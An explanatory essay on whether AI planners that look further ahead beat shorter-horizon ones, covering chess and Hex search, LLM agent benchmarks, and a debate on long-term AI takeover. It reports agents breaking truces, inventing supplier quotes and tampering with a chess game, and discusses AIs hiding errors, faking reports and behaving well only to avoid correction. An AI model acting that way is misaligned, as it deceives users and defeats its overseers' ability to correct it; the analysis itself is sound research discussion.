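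OpenAI Five learned this by playing against itself, and in 2018 it played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day. It always found out who had won, the rules changed only occasionally, and it could start again after a loss. A company can't repeat a failed ten-year investment thousands of times to learn which early losses are worth accepting, so long-term planning might be much harder for an AI to learn in business than in *Dota 2*.

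### How much strength does deeper search add?

Programmers can also change how far a program searches without training it again. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson played copies of his chess program Belle against each other in 20-game matches, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other. The four-ply copy scored 16 points against the three-ply copy, and the five-ply copy scored 14.5 against the four-ply copy.

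Chess ratings put such results on a common scale. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above its opponent should score, on average,

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game. Scoring 16 out of 20 corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, and 14.5 to about 170, though 20 games are too few to be sure that the second gain was really smaller.

The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* reports that by 1980 Belle's special circuits could examine 160,000 positions per second. Thompson estimated that doubling a program's speed was worth about 100 rating points. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes about two and a half doublings and is worth roughly 250 points. But Thompson found that the gain from each extra ply shrank once the program's rating passed about 2000. Matches between copies of a program may also exaggerate the benefit, since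 the deeper copy searches everything its opponent does and a little more.

An extra ply now seems to be worth less. When the forum user jack512 asked in *Computer Chess Strength* whether Thompson's estimate still held, another user put the gain at about 50 rating points, enough to score 57%. This estimate is informal, and it measures something different from Thompson's because modern engines skip many more moves. Skipping moves means an extra ply often takes less than twice as long, but it also leaves more room for error.

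Search made a much larger difference to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues gave it an Elo rating of 5,185 with tree search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network ranked highest. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

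### Replacing search with training

More training can make up for less search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero, a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

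A program trained with ten times as much computing power could play equally well while searching about one-fifteenth as much. For example, a program that needed to examine 450 positions per move would need only 30 after ten times as much training, and 2 after a hundred times as much.

Jones found this surprising because search had seemed to need so much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in every position that might arise. Training can therefore be the better use of compute for a system that will make the same kind of decision many times.

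Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. The same odds would result if each player drew random numbers, twice as many for twice the computing power, and the highest number won. Jones admits that the match may be a coincidence. But strength rose smoothly with computing power in these experiments. In a single position, one extra ply can decide whether a program takes the bait. Over many games, these all-or-nothing differences probably average out into a gradual advantage.

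*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compared search with better judgement of positions on a larger board, 13-by-13 Hex. It tested a trained policy and a heuristic, a set of explicit rules for judging moves. With search, the trained policy won between 81.1% and 99.6% of games against the same policy without search. But the heuristic beat the trained policy in every game when neither used search, and again in every game when both did. Search made the trained policy much stronger, but it didn't catch up because its opponent could search too. Similarly, in the earlier poker experiments, extra lookahead helped little when the evaluation function was poor.

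All these programs searched an exact copy of the game, an advantage that a planner in a market or a negotiation wouldn't have.

### Grandmaster chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) took this substitution further by training a network to approximate the chess engine Stockfish 16 without searching. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the network had 270 million parameters and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. A system can therefore beat nearly every human player without explicitly examining any sequence of future moves.

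The network didn't fully match Stockfish 16, and its makers claimed grandmaster strength only against human opponents. In April 2026, Stockfish had a rating of 3652 on a list of computer ratings, and Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with search, had 3444. These ratings use a different scale from the network's 2895, so they can't be compared directly.

Such a network still depends on search, but the search happens before the game. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that these networks learn from positions that Stockfish has already analysed. Stockfish searches each position, and the network learns to predict the results of that search. A move that the network chooses instantly can therefore still take later consequences into account.

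The network may also work out future moves while choosing its current one. Erik Jenner and colleagues tested this on Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In positions with one clearly best line, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values 92% of the time. Altering the values for the squares involved in those future moves was unusually disruptive to the network's choice of its current move. That disruption is better evidence of lookahead than prediction alone, because it shows that the network was using the information about future moves.

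*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) continued this work with BT4, a stronger Leela network. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, using one pass through its 15 layers for each move. The researchers also tested it without search on puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to five moves, which measure how far ahead a network can look more directly than whole games do.

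A neural network can sometimes judge a position over a longer horizon than a search can cover. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break however long it tries. A program that counts pieces may score the position as winning for the stronger side, and searching further won't correct this, because nothing decisive ever happens. The paper's network found the only move that drew and correctly evaluated the position as a draw. This is one selected example, so we can't infer from it how reliably the network recognises such positions.

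### Slow plans against early engines

In 1968, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet in 1978, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5. Levy usually played quiet moves and waited for the program to weaken its own position, a slow style that worked against early chess programs. He lost the one game in which he tried the Latvian Gambit, a sharp opening that rewards exact calculation.

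This approach gradually stopped working. In 1989, the computer Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0. Garry Kasparov still won a game against X3D Fritz in 2003 by locking the pawns together, which left the program moving its pieces back and forth while he prepared an attack. But by then the best programs rarely allowed such positions, and a human player had to avoid every serious tactical mistake while the plan developed. Some strong players had already begun working with engines instead of playing against them.

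Deeper search let engines calculate more of these plans, and better evaluation functions helped them prepare for the rest. Stockfish's developers, for example, later added a small neural network to improve its evaluation of quiet positions. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed, since engines gained speed, depth and knowledge at the same time. People can still beat a very strong program if they know of a kind of position it misjudges, as they did with the Go program KataGo.

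## Do language-model agents that plan further ahead beat those that do not?

Programmers can set how many moves ahead a chess engine searches, but a language model has no such setting. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in several long competitive games, where an agent may run a business or a civilisation for hundreds of turns. None of these tests varies only how far ahead an agent plans. The winners may have planned further, but they may also have been stronger models, and many losers forgot things or made invalid moves.

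### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests agents with a simulated vending machine business. In the single-player version, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to manage stock, prices, fees and negotiations with suppliers, and the published score averages five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing businesses in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other.

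TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 led the single-player test with an average final balance of about $11,182. In the Arena round of July 24, 2026, it came second.

| Model | Approximate final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 |

The best solo manager therefore didn't win against rivals, although a gap of $400 in one round could easily be luck.

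The Arena also shows how hard it is to infer an agent's horizon from its behaviour. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the three models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split equally when prices match. If Sol keeps the agreement, it earns a third of the 65-cent margin, about 22 cents per customer. If it undercuts, it earns 64 cents per customer until its rivals respond. If they then cut their prices to cost permanently, undercutting is worthwhile only if Sol's discount factor from one price change to the next is below about 0.66. A seller that wants the highest balance at the end of the year should be much more patient than that, so Sol's move looks short-sighted.

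But Sol may have expected the agreement to collapse anyway, or proposed it only to get its rivals to raise their prices before undercutting them. In the second case, the betrayal was part of a plan at least two steps long. The price cut alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Breaking agreements didn't clearly decide who won either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Andon Labs' account of six Arena runs, in which Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes to get better prices from suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six runs. An agent whose business closes after a year has less reason to keep its customers' trust, so some of this behaviour may depend on how long a run lasts.

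A model's willingness to deceive may also affect its score, however far ahead it plans. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less, both alone and in the Arena. This doesn't prove that the better behavior caused the lower earnings.

Some failures have nothing to do with foresight. An agent that thinks its stock has arrived when it hasn't will lose money however far ahead it plans. In the original single-player test, according to The Decoder, every model had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop, and this happened regardless of how much text the model could take in at once.

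### Plans that agents don't carry out

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) studied similar failures in *Civilization VI*, a computer game in which players build up rival civilisations and a game can last 300 turns or more. A player can win in several ways, such as by conquest or completing a space programme. Models from four families played against the game's built-in computer opponents. They had only the information they retrieved with 76 software tools.

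The models won 3 of 23 games, too few wins to rank them. Their instructions recommended checking every 20 turns how close each player was to victory, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they didn't check at all during the last 20 turns.

Andrews and colleagues also compared the agents' written plans with their actions over the next ten turns. With half credit for partly completed plans, the agents carried out between 48.2% and 65.8% of their commitments, depending on the model. Some of the shortfall may reflect sensible changes of plan, and the study doesn't show that more checking would have won more games. But an agent that writes a good plan and carries out only half of it may do no better than one that never planned.

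Tests in which models play each other have a similar problem. In the board game *Diplomacy*, players control seven European powers, make deals, and then move their armies at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested each model in 20 games as France, against the same set of opponents. Larger models scored higher on average, but the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, so part of the difference in scores may come from how well they followed the rules.

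Allowing players to negotiate also cut one model's lead over Kimi-K2 from 3.1 points to 0.65, which is small enough to be chance. Skill at planning moves on the board may therefore matter less when rivals can make deals.

### Training an agent to give up points now

The most detailed evidence on planning horizon comes from *Freeciv*, an open-source game modelled on *Civilization*. Its scoreboard counts things like citizens, technologies and wonders, so a player who invests in growth may fall behind for a while. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair of positions a "scoreboard trap" if the position with the higher current score leads to the worse result later. Under the paper's main rules, 26% of the *Freeciv* pairs examined were traps. The rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last.

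They then showed pairs of positions to five leading language models and asked which would end better. The models were right about four times out of five on other pairs, but only 26% to 34% of the time on traps, where guessing would have been right half the time. GPT-6 Astra did best. Warning the models that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on traps only to between 32% and 38%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current score.

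To train a better judge, Liu and colleagues saved games partway through and played each one to the end many times from that point. They used the results to train CivTelescope, a small language model that served in effect as a long-run evaluation function. It chose correctly in 77.5% of traps.

Liu and colleagues tested whether this would help an agent play. They trained copies of another small model, Qwen3-8B, with three rewards. The first rewarded increases in the current score, the second rewarded only the final score, and the third rewarded increases in CivTelescope's forecast of the final score. Training began with the last 20 turns of a game and started earlier at each stage until it covered all 120. The table shows by how many points each agent's average final score rose during each stage, averaged over three repetitions.

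| Turns left at the start | Current score | Final score only | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 3.68 | 7.11 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 0.83 | 5.04 | 8.94 |
| 120 | 4.87 | 2.87 | 2.77 |

CivTelescope's forecast helped most with 80 turns left, when traps were common and it already separated good positions from bad ones. Rewarding the current score barely helped at that stage. At the start of a full game, however, the forecasts were almost useless. In turns 10 to 29, their correlation with the final score was about 0.1, compared with about 0.35 for the scoreboard.

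After all the training, the agent that had learned from forecasts alone did worst over full games.

| Reward | Average final score | Games in which the agent's civilisation was destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Current score | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Final score only | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Forecast | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Final score early, forecast later | 23.35 | 4.0% |

The best mixture beat the agent trained on the current score by only 0.06 points. At best, more far-sighted training made almost no difference to the final result, and it hurt when the agent relied on it too early. This fits the earlier finding that an inaccurate model makes a long horizon less useful. The agents played only against *Freeciv*'s built-in opponents, so the experiment doesn't show which agent would win if they played each other.

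Developers can also add planning without training the model further. *SAGA* (2026) gives an agent short-term and long-term goals and a separate plan for each area, such as research or defence, so that emergencies don't interrupt its investments. This agent had a higher average score than five other language-model agents in a similar game. It was also the only agent significantly ahead of all the others in city development, which was the first investment the others gave up.

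This suggests that explicit planning can help, but *SAGA* also gave its agent a clearer description of the map and better ways to look things up. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the system with Qwen3-8B, it scored 13.2, and the game rejected 41.6% of the actions it attempted. The model alone scored 7.4. The trained agents all scored above 21 and almost never attempted an illegal action, so training helped this small model much more than adding a planner did.

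### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models lead two rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 18 games against each other and three against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

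The scenario set a deadline in 12 of the 21 games. The other nine had no deadline but stopped after 40 turns at most. The table shows wins and losses in games between different models.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. All six of its wins came in deadline games, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games.

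In game theory, one reason a deadline might matter is that a player in the last turn, like the chain store in the last town, has no future reputation to protect. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected this to continue. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack, and Gemini lost.

However, that game is weak evidence of a long-term plan. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, so it may have switched to attacking only because time was running out. The simulation also occasionally and randomly replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, which turned GPT-5.2's attack into all-out nuclear war.

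The scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. Those with a deadline included threats to a government's survival and fears of a first strike, while those without one included disputes over alliances and shifts of power between the two countries. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of these other differences. He thinks the deadline was the main cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios, but higher stakes could also have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive.

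When GPT-5.2 lost under the simulation's rules in games without a deadline, it may have been pursuing a different goal from its opponents. These defeats don't look like simple failures to see ahead, because it sometimes recognised that its rivals might treat restraint as weakness but stayed restrained, and said it aimed to avoid nuclear escalation. Payne suspects that this preference came from its training on human feedback, but he couldn't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

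Claude's success had more to do with how it handled its reputation. At low levels of escalation, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents never adjusted. With a deadline, it misjudged GPT-5.2. In the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude knew when the game would end, so its mistake was not about how much time was left.

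### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known figures on how well models handle long tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is how long the task would take a skilled person. The 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks the model completes four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data as of October 6, 2026, including these:

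| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Mythos Preview is the newest model in Metavert's table, and companies have since released stronger ones. The upper limits are very uncertain because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the latest models could already do most of them. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

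A model's time horizon doesn't measure how far into the future its goals or calculations reach. A person might need eight hours to convert 500 files to a new format, spending about a minute on each and never planning past the next one. Choosing a chess move might take only a minute but require thinking ten moves ahead. A model could therefore have a long time horizon without planning far ahead, because it rarely makes mistakes or can recover from them.

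METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and research, and the model doesn't face a rival that reacts to its choices. In Payne's games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won most of those with one. Its time horizon was about six hours in both cases, so the figure couldn't be used to predict the difference.

Time horizons are more useful as evidence about reliability. A model that can't keep track of a long task will probably struggle to carry out a long plan against an opponent. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. In a long contest, a rival could exploit those failures even if the model's plan was good.

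### A cleaner test

A cleaner test would use two copies of the same model and change only their horizon. For example, one copy could try to improve its position over the next five turns, while the other tried to get the best result at the end of the game. Both would need the same information, tools and memory. They would also need the same limit on the length of their reasoning, because an agent that plans further ahead usually thinks for longer.

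The earlier opponent-shaping experiment came close to this, but its games were very simple and the planner succeeded by influencing what its rival learned. In a longer game between agents that don't learn from each other, researchers could see whether planning helps without that influence.

An agent told to think about the distant future may not do so. Researchers could check by giving both copies choices between a higher score now and a better result later. If the long-horizon copy didn't choose the later result more often than the other copy, the instruction wouldn't have changed its horizon enough to test whether planning further ahead helps.

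The copies should start from the same saved positions and play each side equally often. Only some of the positions should contain scoreboard traps. If foresight explains the long-horizon copy's advantage, most of that advantage should come from the positions with traps. If it wins just as often in the others, the instructions have probably changed something else, such as how carefully it plays.

Researchers could test deadlines separately by running the same crisis several times, ending it on the same turn each time, and telling both sides, one side or neither in advance which turn is the last. This would keep the stakes the same across runs, unlike in Payne's scenarios.

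The game should also record invalid moves, forgotten plans and missed warnings, so researchers can separate these errors from bad long-term choices. It should keep its official files out of the agents' reach, since some models have tampered with a chess game to win.

Such a test would need many more games than most of these studies ran. If the long-horizon copy's true win rate is 60%, researchers need about 200 independent games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Andrews and colleagues paid between $31 and $229 per full game for one agent, so 200 games between two agents would cost roughly $12,000 to $92,000. A shorter game would cost less, but it must still last long enough for early investments to yield returns.

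## Can people with short-horizon AIs match an AI that plans for itself?

People who face an AI with long-term goals can use other AIs to help them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman therefore argued that the right comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by powerful AIs with short-term goals. They accept that AI will far outperform people in many fields. But they think AIs could take control from humanity only if long-term AIs were so much more useful than short-term ones that anyone without them would fall far behind.

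Their essay uses "short-term" broadly, to include winning a chess game, designing a bridge, driving a car and choosing shares to hold for a week. Maximising a company's value over the next decade would be a long-term goal. A chess engine that gives up its queen to win 20 moves later therefore counts as a short-term AI. The people in the essay's scenario have excellent planners for every bounded task, and lack only an AI that pursues its own goals over many years.

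### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both have superb engineers, so the contest depends on who sets the strategy.

An AI adviser has to explain how each suggestion would improve something the executive can measure. If it proposes selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the executive can check whether the share rises and drop the plan if it doesn't. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice that can be justified only by a huge tree of moves and replies. The firm would have to take the strategy on trust, and would benefit only if it kept following it.

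Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would trust an AI this much, since boards already find it hard to judge human executives. In the discussion after the essay, Barak added that people would accept an AI as a leader only if it were vastly better than they are. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that it might well be that much better. It could also pose as a person, or work through someone who enjoyed the money and status of appearing to be in charge.

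The firm with the human executive gives up any good strategy that its AIs can't explain. How much this hurts the firm depends on whether such strategies work outside games.

### Does skill still help when the future is unpredictable?

Barak and Edelman think these strategies would rarely be worth much, because skill at prediction helps less the further ahead a forecaster looks. Detailed computer models forecast the weather far better than simple methods over days or weeks, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until they do no better than a simple rule, such as predicting the seasonal average. They suggest that economic forecasts follow a similar pattern. Earlier examples showed how errors in a planner's model can ruin a long plan, but by their argument even a much better model would eventually stop helping.

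Kosoy objected that this reasoning applies to systems that settle into a stable pattern of random variation, while wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time. Suppose, for example, that one firm grows on average 2 percentage points a year faster than its rival, but luck typically changes the gap between them by 10 points in either direction each year. If they start level and each year's luck is independent, the faster-growing firm's chance of being ahead rises with time.

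| Years | Chance that the faster-growing firm is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

Nobody can predict either firm's exact size in a hundred years, but predicting which will be larger is fairly easy. A planner could therefore benefit from a steady advantage even in a very unpredictable world.

Barak answered that a simple rule can capture most of what is predictable in the long run, and the rest is noise. Complicated rules also tend to be more sensitive to noise. If the faster firm grows by reinvesting more of its profits, for instance, a human executive can see this and do the same. Kosoy replied that slow and fast processes affect each other, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do now. The example of the firms supports Kosoy's view that a lasting advantage is valuable, but the planner keeps that advantage only if its rivals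 can't recognise or copy what produces it.

Another commenter pointed out that a small edge in foresight can decide a conflict. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might choose a much better time to attack. A small edge can also add up over many bets. A bettor who wins 52% of their bets at even odds and stakes 4% of their money each time, as Kelly's rule recommends, will typically more than double their money over 1,000 bets, while one who wins 50% gains nothing on average.

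These examples don't necessarily favour the long-term AI, because forecasting tomorrow's weather is a short-term task that the people's AIs can do too. The long-term AI needs an edge in something those AIs can't do. With that edge, looking slightly further ahead than its rival may be enough, as it was for the opponent that baited the chess program.

Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. They compare the average scores of men who later worked in different occupations. The table gives some of their figures.

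| Occupation | Score above average, in standard deviations | Annual earnings in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

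But firms also choose leaders for other qualities, which lowers their average score on any single one. Suppose ten unrelated qualities matter equally and firms pick the best person in every thousand overall. The average leader would then be only about 1.1 standard deviations above average in each quality, even though each one helps. The Swedish scores therefore suggest that other qualities matter too, but they don't show that better reasoning would be useless. We also can't infer much from them about an AI that reasons far better than anyone who took the test.

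Barak agreed that some people have a talent for leadership, but thought success also depended on how well they suited the situation. Steve Jobs, for example, did far better at Apple than at his other computer company, NeXT. Kosoy answered that circumstances affect success in every field, and that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very one-sided results.

### Can developers build AIs that have only short-term goals?

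The human executive also needs powerful AIs that have no long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman expect developers to build them, because long-term objectives give an AI less to learn from. Suppose an AI earns a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will earn the reward in about 60% of attempts at a 10-step task, but only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task.

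Since 2022, companies have trained language models on much longer tasks, so this obstacle seems less serious than the essay suggests. It may still be serious for plans that take years and can't be repeated.

Barak and Edelman also argue that a model learns most of its abilities in training, not on the job. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens, or pieces of text, each year. That worker would need about 500,000 years to read a trillion tokens of a model's training data. Barak and Edelman give the figure as 5 million years, ten times too high, but the difference is still enormous.

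If somebody built a powerful AI with long-term goals, developers might be able to extract its useful parts and use them for short-term tasks. Barak and Edelman note that Stockfish's developers took ideas from AlphaZero. The network that learned to predict Stockfish's judgements is a clearer example, because it gained much of the skill of a deep search without doing any search. But such a network also learns any mistakes in the judgements it copies, so people who extracted a module from an AI they didn't trust would have to check the module's advice.

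People would also have to tell a short-horizon AI what to do. Kosoy gave the example of a cyberwar against a long-term AI, in which people using short-term AIs might find it hard to define what counts as preventing an attack. Barak replied that security experts already catalogue and score software weaknesses, so an AI could learn to find them. Kosoy accepted that hacking was an especially bad example, but noted that a proof that software is secure can miss a flaw in the hardware. Verifying that defences against a biological attack were foolproof would be harder still.

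### How short-term training could produce long-term goals

An AI trained only on short tasks might still end up with a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman think this would happen consistently only if the goal helped the AI do better at those tasks. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low reward now, and collect high rewards later because the test was easy to pass. They argue the AI would have no reason to do this if its developers rewarded each task separately.

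Paul Christiano described how training an AI on short-term results could lead it to care about the long term. People often judge code by running it and seeing what happens in the first hour. An AI trained on those results may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to hide errors or fake user reports. When the developers discover the tampering weeks later, they penalise it and train the AI again. The AI may then learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that they would eventually catch. In the second case, it has a reason to care about what people will discover in the distant future.

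Suppose 95% of AIs have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now to avoid correction. If each round of corrections removes half of those that tamper, the AIs with long-term goals make up 63% of those left after five rounds. Honest AIs would survive too, but the developers couldn't tell them apart by behaviour from the AIs that behave well only to avoid correction.

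Christiano also suggested a more direct route, in which an AI that happened to acquire a long-term goal early in training might perform well on every short task so that its developers wouldn't change that goal. Barak asked how an AI trained only on short tasks would come to have such a goal. In their essay, Barak and Edelman accept that this could happen for subtle reasons, but they expect it to be easier to avoid than the problems with an AI deliberately built to pursue long-term goals.

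As a protection, Barak proposed dividing the work among AIs with separate objectives. One AI could propose a feature, another write the code and a third test it. Every proposal would have to improve something people understand, such as how quickly a website loads. Developers could also avoid training the AIs further on the results of their real work.

Christiano liked this idea but wasn't sure how far it would work. He compared it to people with no software experience overseeing senior engineers who care only about looking good today. The engineers can criticise each other's work, but the overseers still have to decide whom to believe. He roughly guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using similar techniques. He could accept a claim of a 75% chance of avoiding serious trouble, but thought 99% would be hard to defend. Barak preferred not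 to put probabilities on such events.

### What happened to human and computer chess teams

In chess tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and engines consistently beat engines playing alone, according to Barak and Edelman. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017 and engines became much stronger. They presume that the human partner no longer has anything to add.

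The lack of tournaments is weak evidence, since organisers may have lost interest. But a stronger engine could make its human partner unnecessary. Suppose an engine makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 moves, and its partner corrects half of them but also replaces 1% of its good moves with bad ones. The partner corrects 25 moves and spoils about 10, so the team plays better than the engine alone. If a newer engine makes only 2 mistakes in 1,000 moves, the same partner corrects 1 and still spoils about 10, so the engine would play better without the partner.

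Barak and Edelman don't treat this as evidence against human executives, because winning a chess game is a short-term goal and they expect computers to take over such tasks. A firm's strategy is harder to test because nobody can replay a decade to see whether overruling the AI was a mistake. That makes it harder for an AI to learn good strategy, but also harder for people to notice when they have become the weaker partner.

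People can still help an AI that has a weakness they don't share. An amateur sitting beside KataGo could have pointed out the ring attack, and the organiser of a match can stop an opponent from editing the files. People don't have to play as well as the engine to help in these ways, but they do have to know when to step in.

### Services, tools and agents

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a broader version of Barak and Edelman's division of labour. He described advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as designing a chip, translating a document or testing a program. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could improve quickly and eventually do almost any work without anyone building a single agent with its own plans for the world. People would choose what to ask for and combine the results.

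The writer Gwern Branwen argued a few years earlier that agents, which act for themselves, would outcompete tools that only inform or advise people. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action. It can also become more capable by choosing what data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power. Companies would therefore have strong reasons to turn their tools into agents, even if everyone thought tools were safer.

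Gwern's argument applies less to Barak and Edelman's short-term AIs than to AIs that only advise, because short-term AIs can also act. A trading program can buy and sell by itself while aiming only at next week's return. People then have to approve only the larger decisions, and how much the delay matters depends on the contest. If an executive takes a day over each of ten strategic decisions a year, the delays add up to less than 3% of the year. But in a cyberattack that lasts an hour, waiting an hour for approval could mean losing the whole contest.

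Choosing experiments can also be a bounded task, as long as people reward preparations that become useful only later. Drexler's services might therefore match an agent if people know which preparations to reward, but could fall behind if the agent discovers for itself which ones will matter.

### Copying the planner's strategy

If an AI's strategy works, people might use something similar for their own ends. This is called strategy-stealing, after a proof about board games such as Hex. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, because an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

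Christiano applies a similar idea to the long-term future. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with different goals controls 1%. People could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group did as well as the AI, people should expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano credits this argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

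The argument requires that whatever the AI does to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources can do something comparable. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. People don't yet know exactly what they want from the distant future, so they need influence they can use flexibly later, such as money. If the AI makes a profitable investment, an AI that works for people can make a similar one and put the profits in their account.

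Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. He lists eleven ways it could fail. He worries most that people may not be able to build AIs that reliably do what they want. An AI could also threaten people with an engineered plague that wouldn't harm the AI itself, and people would have no equivalent threat.

One of the eleven comes from differences in patience. People care about many things besides the distant future, so they might invest only a tenth of their resources in it while the AI invests everything. An AI that started with 1% of all resources would then have 1 unit invested for every 9.9 that people had, or about 9% of the total. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. If both investments then grow at the same rate, the AI's share stays at about 9%.

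This works only if people set their tenth aside and don't spend any of it. If they kept spending from all their wealth, like the spender in the earlier example, the AI's share would keep growing. Christiano suggests that the majority could respond by taxing savers.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thought Christiano was too relaxed about this, because even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's value if they later wished they had cared more about it. He also saw a conflict between an AI that respects people's short-term preferences and one that can compete over the long term. People may not recognise which resources will matter, and they can't copy a strategy they don't understand.

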